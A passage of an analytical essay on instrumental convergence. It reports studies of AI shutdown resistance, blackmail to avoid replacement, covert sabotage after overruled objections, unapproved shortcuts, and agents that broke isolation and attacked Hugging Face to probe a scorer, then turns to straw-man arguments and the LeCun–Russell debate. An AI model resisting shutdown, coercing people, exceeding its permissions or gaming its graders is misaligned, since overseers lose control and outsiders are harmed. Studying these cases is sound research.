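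| Its instructions were unclear or in conflict | Clearer instructions | None of the versions |

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes in detail the best-known experiment on shutdown, by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

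Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were the problem, since the models were told both to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without advance warning, and in 84% when the prompt told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When the prompt also said that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes mistook the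 shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

Another of their results fits the first explanation in the table just as well as the third. Gemini and two OpenAI models always complied when the request to shut down came after the maths was finished. An agent that wanted to stay on only to complete its task would also comply, because staying on would no longer help it. The result counts against these models valuing survival for its own sake, but neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's depends on that idea.

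In an online discussion of the experiment, a reader argued that a system that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish is reasoning just as the thesis predicts, and that a clear order merely outweighs that reasoning. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that the behaviour fitted a "narrow" form of instrumental convergence, tied to the current task, but saw no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader replied that the danger doesn't require a general tendency, since an agent could work out anew for each task that survival would help.

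The reader was right about what the thesis says, but the researcher had a good point about degree, because a motive that one sentence in a prompt can override falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this gives much reason to expect resistance where an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The maths test was a single task that involved no significant harm to anyone, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model out of thirteen. The last point is weaker if an argument for catastrophe requires only that some systems misbehave.

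### Blackmail and stories about AI

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most scenarios the model threatened to expose the affair, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and the company wrote in its safety report that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself. The test therefore can't show how often the model would choose blackmail if it also had ethical ways to preserve itself.

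Anthropic's wider study that year, *Agentic Misalignment*, found that models from several companies resorted to blackmail. In one variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities, but most still blackmailed. This counts against the explanation from task subgoals, since there was no assigned task for the replacement to endanger. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes: a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

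A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour mainly to gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They think Claude, in an unfamiliar role, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in its training text tend to do. Anthropic, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and "interested in self-preservation".

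Their best evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't make sabotage more useful, so the difference is hard to explain as means-end reasoning about the task.

The evidence from retraining is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think the training changed what the model expects an AI to do. But such stories might also change what a model values, which would improve its behaviour even if it reasoned carefully about means and ends. In another experiment, training on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from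 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave good reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. That seems at least as much like a change in values as a change in expectations.

If imitation is the main explanation, the result only partly fits Omohundro's claim. The behaviour was present until Anthropic trained against it, much as "unless explicitly counteracted" would suggest. But Omohundro predicted that systems would arrive at self-protection by working out what served their goals, whereas this behaviour would have come from other people's writing about AI. A system trained on different text might not have the tendency at all. There would also be little reason to expect the tendency to strengthen as systems get better at planning, as Bostrom's argument implies it would. Blackmail could still harm the engineer even if the system was only imitating what it had read.

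*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes behaviour that fits none of the three explanations well. In one simulation, a model secretly undermined an experiment at an AI company after its objections to the experiment had failed. It was working against its assigned task, apparently because it disapproved of the task. Ten of the twelve models tested never did this covertly. Lynch and colleagues warn that they looked for scenarios that would produce failures, so their failure rates are not a good guide to ordinary use. Still, the case complicates Thorstad's example of the bank, because scruples can also bring an agent into conflict with the people it works for.

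### Changing how useful a shortcut is

One direct way to test whether a system does something because it is useful is to vary how useful it is and hold other things fixed. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this with ten models in *Instrumental Choices*. They wrote seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving a training run before a cost-control system ends it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without the required approval. Each task had eight variants, and every model did every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

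The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rates in different variants are more informative than the total:

| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
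| Saying that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential language to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last row is good evidence for the explanation from usefulness. Models took a permitted shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. In most of the audited cases, the model had tried the official procedure first. The effect of vague rules suggests that unclear instructions also played some part. Dramatic wording made no difference, which would be unexpected if the models were acting out a story about a threatened AI.

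This is also a little surprising if the first explanation is right, because an agent that weighs a rule against the value of success should break the rule more readily when more depends on success. Perhaps the models didn't believe the wording, or weren't weighing anything.

The blocked variants come close to a direct test of the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, because the models needed the shortcut to complete the task. They took it in 37 of 210 runs. In some of the other runs they may not have noticed it, but in one, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the task unfinished. So usefulness made the behaviour more likely, but still not likely, at least among models with extensive training in following rules. This result is easy to accept for someone who reads Omohundro's drives as incentives, as he himself did in 2012, but it is more of a problem for someone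 who takes Bostrom's "likely to be pursued" at face value.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Some of the shortcuts are not classic examples of power-seeking, and blocking the official procedure also changed what the models had to do to bypass it. Eleven transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, but only one of those involved a shortcut.

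### Training by reward, and a change of prompt

If systems learn to pursue instrumental goals because those goals help them succeed, one might expect more of this behaviour after reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for it in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The study used InstrumentalEval, which has 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

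After training on example answers, the model gave such responses in 19 of the 76 scenarios. The number rose to 29 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 35 early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions in areas like maths and programming. It then fell to 9 in the finished model. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning, and the peak may be partly noise, since the copies of the model on either side of it scored 26 and 29. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The fall is better supported, because the two judges agreed on 88% of the final answers and a larger version of the model also ended lower than it started. The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which could have affected the results if the model had learned to reason at greater length.

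The result counts against the simple claim that more reinforcement learning always leads to more instrumental behaviour, but it doesn't show much more than that. Solving maths problems gives a model little occasion to gather resources or avoid shutdown, so this training may never make either useful.

Scores on the same benchmark also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short passage to each scenario, either encouraging the model to preserve its ability to act or forbidding deception and resistance to shutdown. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave instrumental answers 81.69% of the time with the first passage and 2.82% with the second. He didn't test the model without either passage, so the figures don't show what it does by default, which is what Omohundro's claim is about. Hoscilowicz treats the scores as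 labels for outputs and draws no conclusions about motives.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All these experiments are artificial to some degree. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

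Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, but they still tried to get a passing score. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had solved the task. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

This is the clearest case so far of AI agents harming outsiders to pursue a subgoal that nobody gave them. The agents thought information about the scorer would help them get a good score. Unclear instructions don't explain the attack well, because agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Imitation is harder to rule out, especially since the agents could read and copy one another. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is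 strange behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. It is a little less strange for agents that thought they had already spoiled their chances, since they had less to lose.

The incident supports Goal Pursuit for these agents in this situation. It also makes Carlsmith's claim that some systems will seek power in unintended ways more plausible, although these agents were in a test and did far less damage than he had in mind. It is weaker evidence of convergence. The agents came from only a few models and shared nearly the same goal, so we would expect them to settle on the same means. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analysed only those that had used the shared message board, so we can't tell from its data how many others would have behaved the same way. The investigators also had to read much of the material with AI tools that they describe as often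 unreliable.

### Range and degree

A proper test of convergence would give one system many unrelated final goals, keep its situation the same, and see whether it pursued the same means each time. None of these studies does that. The goals they assign are mostly short tasks, and the models come from a few companies that train on much of the same text. Ten models are therefore a poor sample of the wide range of agents in Bostrom's thesis.

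Omohundro's claim faces a different difficulty because it concerns how agents behave by default. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a defender can say that its training counteracted the drives. Testing the claim would require a very capable agent that nobody had trained to behave well. The raw Qwen3 models are perhaps the closest example here, and they gave instrumental answers about a quarter of the time even when the prompt forbade them. But raw models are bad at following any instruction, so this result may reflect that weakness more than any drives.

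The studies can reveal even less about how far an agent would go. An agent that needs 500 credits to finish a task and takes them from another team has shown that it will break a rule, but not whether it would take a million if it could. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had more freedom and went much further, but many of their runs ended while the attack was under way.

It also isn't clear that the behaviour grows with capability. The strongest models in Palisade's test resisted shutdown most, while two of the strongest in *Instrumental Choices* took no shortcuts. Companies improve their models' abilities and their safety training at the same time, so comparing one release with the next can't separate their effects. Carlsmith worries most about a system that is almost certain to succeed if it tries to take over. Researchers can tell a model that it is in that position, but they then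 have to work out whether it believed them.

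## When attacking one version of a thesis is a straw man

Suppose a critic points out that GPT-5.5 took no improper shortcuts in 168 test runs and concludes that instrumental convergence is a myth. A defender will probably accuse her of attacking a straw man, which means refuting a misstated version of an opponent's view instead of the real one. Because the thesis has so many versions, almost any criticism of it invites this reply. Philosophers who study argument have tried to work out when the accusation is fair, and some have noticed that the accuser can be the one at fault.

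### Misstating, selecting and inventing

The textbook straw man distorts an opponent's claim. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey imagine someone who suggests changing the job interviews at a philosophy conference and is told that abandoning the whole system would be a bad idea. A critic of Omohundro makes the same mistake if she drops the words "sufficiently advanced" from his claim and then uses an ordinary laptop as a counterexample.

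A critic can also mislead without distorting what an opponent said. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a form in which the critic picks a weak opponent and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is. Aikin and Casey call this a weak man. In their example, a supporter of local food gives several reasons for buying it, and a critic shows that one of them, the saving in transport fuel, amounts to very little. He then calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered the other reasons.

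The LessWrong Wiki's sentence that "all advanced AIs" will pursue certain goals is a convenient weak man for critics of instrumental convergence. A critic can quote it accurately and refute it, and people who have never read Bostrom may assume that she has refuted him too. *The weak man*, a blog discussion, suggests asking what other arguments there are for a belief whenever someone rejects it by refuting one.

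A hollow man is a view that nobody holds. The critic invents it and attributes it to "some people", so nobody can complain of being misquoted. An example is "Some people think every computer secretly wants to kill us". Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit isn't a hollow man, because he names the argument he thinks depends on it, and readers can check whether it does.

According to Aikin and Casey, none of these moves is wrong in itself. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her violin sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about her intonation. The moves become fallacies when someone uses them to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent seem not worth listening to. Refuting a weak argument is useful if many people believe it, as long as the critic doesn't pretend to have refuted the better ones. A critic can therefore legitimately attack the wiki's sentence if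 they also say that Bostrom's claim is more careful.

*What are the limits of the weak man* makes a stronger case for attacking weak versions. It argues that if careful defenders of a belief keep having to correct the careless ones, we should wonder how the careless ones happened to be right. This is a reason to look more closely at the belief, but it proves little. Many people who accept evolution think that humans descend from chimpanzees, and biologists have to correct them even though the theory is sound.

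### When there is no exact view to misstate

An accusation of misrepresentation assumes that the opponent had a definite view. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, doubts that people always have one. He imagines a candidate for a university post who says he has written "a number of books" on the topic. A committee member can find only one. The candidate replies that he was also counting co-authored books, plus one about to appear and one he has yet to submit. Depending on what counts as a book, he has written one or several, and he may never have thought about which he meant. Lewiński concludes that some supposed straw men are reasonable disputes about what a word should mean.

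Bostrom's phrase "many intelligent agents" is ambiguous. A critic might take "many" to mean most of the agents that people could build, while a defender takes it to mean a fair number of them. Neither misstates Bostrom, because he never specified which he meant. They would do better to ask which reading his conclusions need. However, "many" can't reasonably be read as "all".

### Is there a duty to steelman?

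Critics may be able to avoid straw men by steelmanning, which means improving an opponent's argument before attacking it. If a critic rebuts only a weak version, the opponent can quickly repair it, and the critic has to start again. Critics may also miss a good reason that is badly worded, because people tend to notice the flaws in arguments for conclusions they dislike.

Stevens (2021) argues in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* that critics also have a moral duty to interpret people charitably, though other considerations can outweigh it. Anyone who starts an argument at least pretends to weigh the other person's reasons. A critic who doesn't try to find out what those reasons are takes advantage of an opponent who is trying to understand hers. Asking for clarification isn't always enough, because the opponent may be unable to state the point more clearly, and the critic may not notice that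 another reading exists.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a related practice, the Rapoport Rules. A critic who follows them begins by stating the opposing argument vividly and charitably, and by saying what she accepts in it and has learned from it. In *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)* (2026), Sunstein thinks academics should normally do this, partly because it makes readers more likely to trust them. But he sees less point in it when the argument contains a plain mistake of logic or fact.

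The main objection to steelmanning is that it can replace what somebody believes with what they ought to have believed. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger points out that what a person believes is a question of fact. Swapping the belief for a better one makes the original mistake harder to notice and learn from. In *Against steelmanning*, the economics blogger Noah Smith warns that steelmanning can turn into "sanewashing", in which a writer makes a dishonest case for a view he thinks is wrong.

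Aikin and Casey call an improvement of this sort an iron man when it goes too far. Their best example is a 2012 television interview in which Leslie Stahl mentioned that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. The Republican politician Eric Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts outweighed his increases. That claim is much more defensible, but Cantor hadn't made it, and attributing it to him made Stahl look as if she had got her facts wrong. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity*, finds the same difficulty in any dispute between two sides, because interpreting one side generously makes the other look worse.

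Critics and defenders of instrumental convergence could easily end up arguing about different versions of the thesis. Suppose a critic objects to the claim in Omohundro's 2008 paper that systems "of any design" will have the drives, and a defender answers with his 2016 sentence about the chess player who should avoid getting switched off. The critic then seems to have missed the obvious point that a player can't win games while switched off.

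A demand for charity can also be a way to avoid answering an objection. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens cites Lockard's observation that an arguer can use such a demand to reject an objection without showing why it fails. The objector then has to either rescue the argument from her own criticism or look dim or mean-spirited.

Stevens's solution is to separate two kinds of charity. "Egocentric" charity means looking for a reading that the critic herself would find convincing. "Emic" charity means trying to see why the argument convinced its author. She thinks a critic needs both, and should usually understand the author's reasons before asking what is right about them. A decision theorist who reads Omohundro and finds only Tarsney's point about having more options has used only egocentric charity. He has found a better argument but lost Omohundro's prediction that machines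 will repair their own inconsistencies, which is the part Bales disputes.

How much a critic should improve an argument depends on what she is trying to find out. If she wants to know whether Omohundro's paper succeeds, she should describe its argument accurately. But if she wants to know whether advanced AI would be dangerous, she learns little from refuting a poor argument for the danger and has to look for better ones. She can do both honestly if she says which claims are Omohundro's and which improvements are hers.

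### The castle and the courtyard

Defenders can also cause confusion by using a bold claim but defending only a modest one. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compares this to a medieval castle. The bold claim is the bailey, the pleasant land where people want to live, which has only a ditch for protection. The modest claim is the motte, a dark stone tower that attackers can't easily take. The defenders retreat to the tower when attacked and return to the land when the attackers give up. Shackel was writing about postmodernists, but the blogger Scott Alexander, in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), helped popularize the comparison for arguments of every kind.

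The simplest case is an ambiguous sentence with a trivial reading and an exciting one. "Power is useful for almost any goal" can be read both ways. It needs far more evidence if "power" means control over other people than if it means the ability to achieve goals.

Shackel tests for this by taking a passage in which Michel Foucault makes dramatic claims about truth and replacing the word "truth" with the definition Foucault gives elsewhere. The passage becomes a rather dull description of social institutions. The same substitution turns the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power into something like "for most goals, the best plan tends to lead to places from which one could achieve many other goals". This is still a real result, but it no longer sounds like a prediction of conquest.

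Shackel says that this diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. That is too strong, because someone who moves between two claims might be right about both. The diagnosis shows only that a defence of the modest claim has not supported the bold one. *A motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) also notes that obscurities in Shackel's account complicate his stronger claims. Moving between claims is still harmful, because it lets the defender blame the critic. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* describes how a pseudoscientist who switches between versions of a theory may then accuse his critics of misrepresenting him.

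People can make bold and modest versions of a claim without anyone having retreated. If Omohundro makes a sweeping claim and Tarsney defends a narrow one, neither has changed position. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, treats a group as one party to an argument only while its members consistently argue for the same position, and people who believe in instrumental convergence often don't. Openly giving up a claim is also legitimate. Carlsmith did what critics hope for when he replaced his earlier account with a narrower one. A retreat is a trick only if somebody then goes back to the bold claim as if they had never given it up.

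### What each refutation leaves standing

Whether a critic has claimed too much is partly a matter of logic. Refuting a modest claim also removes any bolder claim that entails it, but not the other way round. Refuting the bold claim can still make the modest one less likely. If a bold claim $B$ entails a modest claim $M$, and all we learn is that $B$ is false, then

$$P(M \mid \text{not } B) = \frac{P(M) - P(B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

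Suppose a reader gives Goal Pursuit a probability of 60% and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit 20%. If she learns that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false, her confidence in Goal Pursuit should fall to 50%, because one of the ways it could have been true has been ruled out. The critic who showed this has given her a reason to be less confident in Goal Pursuit, but has not refuted it.

The table applies this to the main versions, using the three claims that Thorstad separates.

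| What a critic shows | What falls | What is left standing |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficiently advanced system lacks a drive that nobody counteracted | Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design" | Bostrom's thesis and all three of Thorstad's claims |
| Goal Realization is false | Bostrom's thesis, and the usual reason to believe Goal Pursuit | Goal Pursuit, if agents seek these things out of habit or imitation |
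| Usefulness doesn't make pursuit likely | Bostrom's thesis, which includes that inference | Goal Realization, and Goal Pursuit if something else supports it |
| Goal Pursuit is false | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and Bostrom's thesis | Goal Realization, and the claim that some deployed systems will seek dangerous amounts of power |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false | Arguments that need a wide range of dangerous agents | Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit, Bostrom's thesis and the claim about some deployed systems |
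| No deployed system will seek enough power to disempower humanity | Carlsmith's argument | The other versions, as claims about agents that people could build |
| A system doesn't meet a theorem's assumptions | The theorem as evidence about that system | The proof and every informal version |

Bostrom's thesis appears in several rows because it claims that certain goals are useful to agents and infers that agents will pursue them. A critic can therefore refute the thesis by showing that this inference fails, even if both claims are true.

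People most often get the last row wrong. A theorem has the form "if $A$, then $C$". If $A$ is false of some system, $C$ may still be true, just as a street can be wet when it isn't raining. Turner's point that training doesn't have to produce agents that want reward is a good reason not to apply his first theorem to trained agents. It doesn't show that those agents will let us switch them off, or that Bostrom was wrong to think survival would be useful to them.

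### Who has to say which version is at issue?

Critics choose what to attack, and they can easily name an author and quote a sentence. Thorstad prints Bostrom's whole statement before dividing it, so readers can judge whether he divided it fairly. If a critic attacks "the instrumental convergence argument" without quoting anyone, her readers can't tell whether she has refuted a view that matters or a similar one that is easier to refute.

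But a critic can't quote a version nobody has stated. If someone argues that AI may end humanity and cites instrumental convergence as a premise, he knows better than anyone which version he is relying on. He might mean that power is useful, that many agents will seek it, or that a few will seek enough of it to rule us. If he leaves his critics to guess, he is partly to blame when they guess wrong.

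Each writer who relies on instrumental convergence is responsible for his own conclusion, and can say which version of the thesis that conclusion depends on. He can't answer for everyone else who uses the phrase, just as Bostrom isn't responsible for what a wiki says about him.

It seems fairest to ask whoever draws a conclusion from the thesis to say first which version they mean. A critic who then attacks a different version can't claim to have answered them. Bostrom partly did this by labelling one sentence as his thesis, but his later argument about extinction also needed a claim about how far a particular agent would go.

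### Checks for a non-expert

An outsider can't catch every straw man. Aikin and Casey note in *Straw man* (2017) that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation. But people who have never studied decision theory can still spot some signs of one.

One way to tell whether a critic is attacking a straw man is to check whether she quotes her target. If she does, the surrounding passage is worth reading too, since Bostrom writes in his abstract about what agents "will" do, but in his thesis only about what they are "likely" to do. The date of the source also matters, because power is not one of the five values on Bostrom's 2012 list. The writers Tarsney cites as sympathetic to power as a convergent goal, such as Turner and Carlsmith, published later, so a critic of "power-seeking" should quote them.

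A critic who writes "AI doomers believe" without naming anyone who holds the view may also be attacking a straw man. If the critic attributes the view to an anonymous web page, a reader should check whether the critic also mentions any of the thesis's better-known defenders.

The next step is to compare a critic's conclusion with what the critic refuted. The critic who cited GPT-5.5 concluded too much, because one well-behaved model doesn't refute a claim about many agents. She could fairly have concluded that a capable system can pass up a useful shortcut, at least in a test.

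Suppose a defender of the thesis answers doubts about an AI takeover by saying that no machine can achieve its goal while switched off. Whether this retreat to a weaker claim was a trick depends on what he says next. If he goes back to predicting a takeover as though he had dealt with the objection, he has made the move that Shackel describes. If he admits that he can defend only the weaker claim, he has conceded the point, and the critic has no reason to keep attributing the stronger claim to him.

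## Three disputes over which version was attacked

Well-known AI researchers have argued in public about instrumental convergence, or about arguments close to it, at least three times since 2019. Each time, somebody complained that the critic had attacked the wrong argument. Most of the texts are still online, so readers can check the complaints against them.

### LeCun and Zador against Russell

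In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover. They say we expect anything intelligent to want dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, and doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. They add that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection.

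The fear LeCun and Zador describe comes from films. HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on its crew to save itself, and Skynet starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They don't mention Omohundro, Bostrom or any other researcher who worries about AI. Yet they conclude that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, which dismisses every motive, including ones they haven't discussed. They also write that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal. Omohundro and Bostrom could agree, because their argument is about means. A chess robot with no instincts still can't win games while unplugged, so the point about evolution doesn't answer that argument.

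LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the argument that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it couldn't make money afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a toy Markov decision process. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would interfere with probability $\varepsilon$, then

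$$E[\text{leave the button alone}] = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad E[\text{press it}] = 1$$

The robot does better by pressing the button however small $\varepsilon$ is, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so. Russell said nobody could address this point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. Adding a safeguard to Russell's model shows what he meant. If switching off the human costs the robot $h$, it presses the button only when

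$$1-h > 1-\varepsilon, \quad \text{that is,} \quad h < \varepsilon$$

With a 1% chance of interference, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop it. LeCun's reply therefore addresses the argument, because he accepts that the incentive exists and proposes to outweigh it. Omohundro had allowed for something similar when he wrote "unless explicitly counteracted". Russell was right that nobody can refute his calculation, but LeCun was disputing whether anyone would build the robot it describes.

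However, the penalty covers only the button. Zador argued that killing people would hardly ever be the best plan, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador had given a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but he assumed that it would protect itself somehow. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that an objective would need too many such exceptions for designers to list them all, and that companies have commercial reasons to release systems before getting this right.

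LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to stay on. This fits the later experiments in which language models accepted a shutdown as soon as they had finished their maths, but it doesn't help with Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. He also expected a specialised machine, built only to stop a rogue AI, to beat it if the two had similar computing power. Finally, he thought instrumental goals were much weaker motives than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. Of all his replies, this one bears most directly on how far an agent would go. But orangutans are poor evidence for it, because an animal that lives alone gains little from dominating its neighbours.

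LeCun's proposal to add new terms to an objective when problems appeared assumes that the machine will let people do so. Omohundro and Bostrom both predict that an agent will often try to keep its goals unchanged. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio came closest to raising this problem when he suggested that a very capable system might foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could build equally capable systems to set it, and compared them to the part of some neural networks that judges another part's output. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased.

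Late in the exchange, Russell described his target more broadly, saying that Omohundro's objection applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which he called the "standard model" of AI. His example was a social media platform built to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this years earlier, and Russell took that as proof that a powerful company had chosen the wrong objective. Both had a point, but the example can't show whether an AI would resist correction, because the software that ranked Facebook's posts wasn't trying to stop anyone from changing it.

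LeCun also denied that the standard model described existing systems. He said that engineers train them in advance to do well on an objective, and that the systems then carry out the task without regard to that objective. Turner later made a similar point against his own theorem. LeCun also said that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new ways to achieve an objective in the real world. That claim has held up less well, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found such a way.

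So Russell's complaint that LeCun was missing the point is right about the article but not about LeCun's comments, which state the argument accurately and answer it. By the end, LeCun said they differed because he thought it unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a system that had a bad objective, was impossible to modify, and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. A comment on another copy of the exchange, *Debate between Yann LeCunn, Stuart Russell, and more*, said they differed in method, with Russell wanting a theory in advance and LeCun preferring to fix problems as they arise.

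Turner criticizes both sides in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He writes that they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, given some view of the world and of the objectives the system might have. Zador's guess that killing everyone is almost never optimal was at least a claim of this kind, but he gave no calculation to support it.

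LeCun didn't stick to his better replies. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* reports that he later told the *Financial Times* that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, or Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. By then he knew that his most prominent opponents' arguments didn't rely on such a desire.

His premise about evolution may not hold forever either. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI systems able to evolve might pose risks long before they reached human-level intelligence. Selection could favour systems that persist and spread, even if none of them had worked out that survival was useful.

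### Amodei's essay and the argument from competition

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rejects two opposite answers to the question of whether AI systems might turn on people. The optimistic answer is that they can't, because companies train AI to do what people ask and nothing would give it a dangerous impulse. In a footnote, Amodei says he doesn't think this is a straw man, since he understands LeCun to hold it. That is a fair summary of *Don't Fear the Terminator*, but it is less fair to LeCun's comments on Facebook, where he expected mistakes, agreed that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, and listed what people could do if the safeguards failed.

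In Amodei's account, pessimists argue that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. A company trains a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model learns that power is generally useful, and comes either to want it for its own sake or to reason about each task in a way that leads to power. It then behaves the same way in the real world. Amodei objects that pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a definitive proof.

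Amodei says this argument goes back at least twenty years but cites nobody who makes it. It differs from Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, which don't depend on how companies train AI. Bostrom also wrote "likely" where Amodei has "inevitably". Refuting the claim that power-seeking is certain doesn't refute the claim that it is likely, though Amodei also denies that first principles show AI misalignment to be even probable.

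Amodei says the argument hides many assumptions, but he discusses only one in detail, the assumption that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's research suggests that models are much more complicated. They pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their pretraining text, and post-training seems mostly to select among them. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means itself.

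This is a good objection to inferring what a model will do from what would be useful to it, but having several goals doesn't make power useless. A model that wanted to cure diseases, write good software and be kind could do more of all three with more computers. It might refrain from seizing them if it cared about something the seizure would damage, but that depends on what its goals are, not how many it has.

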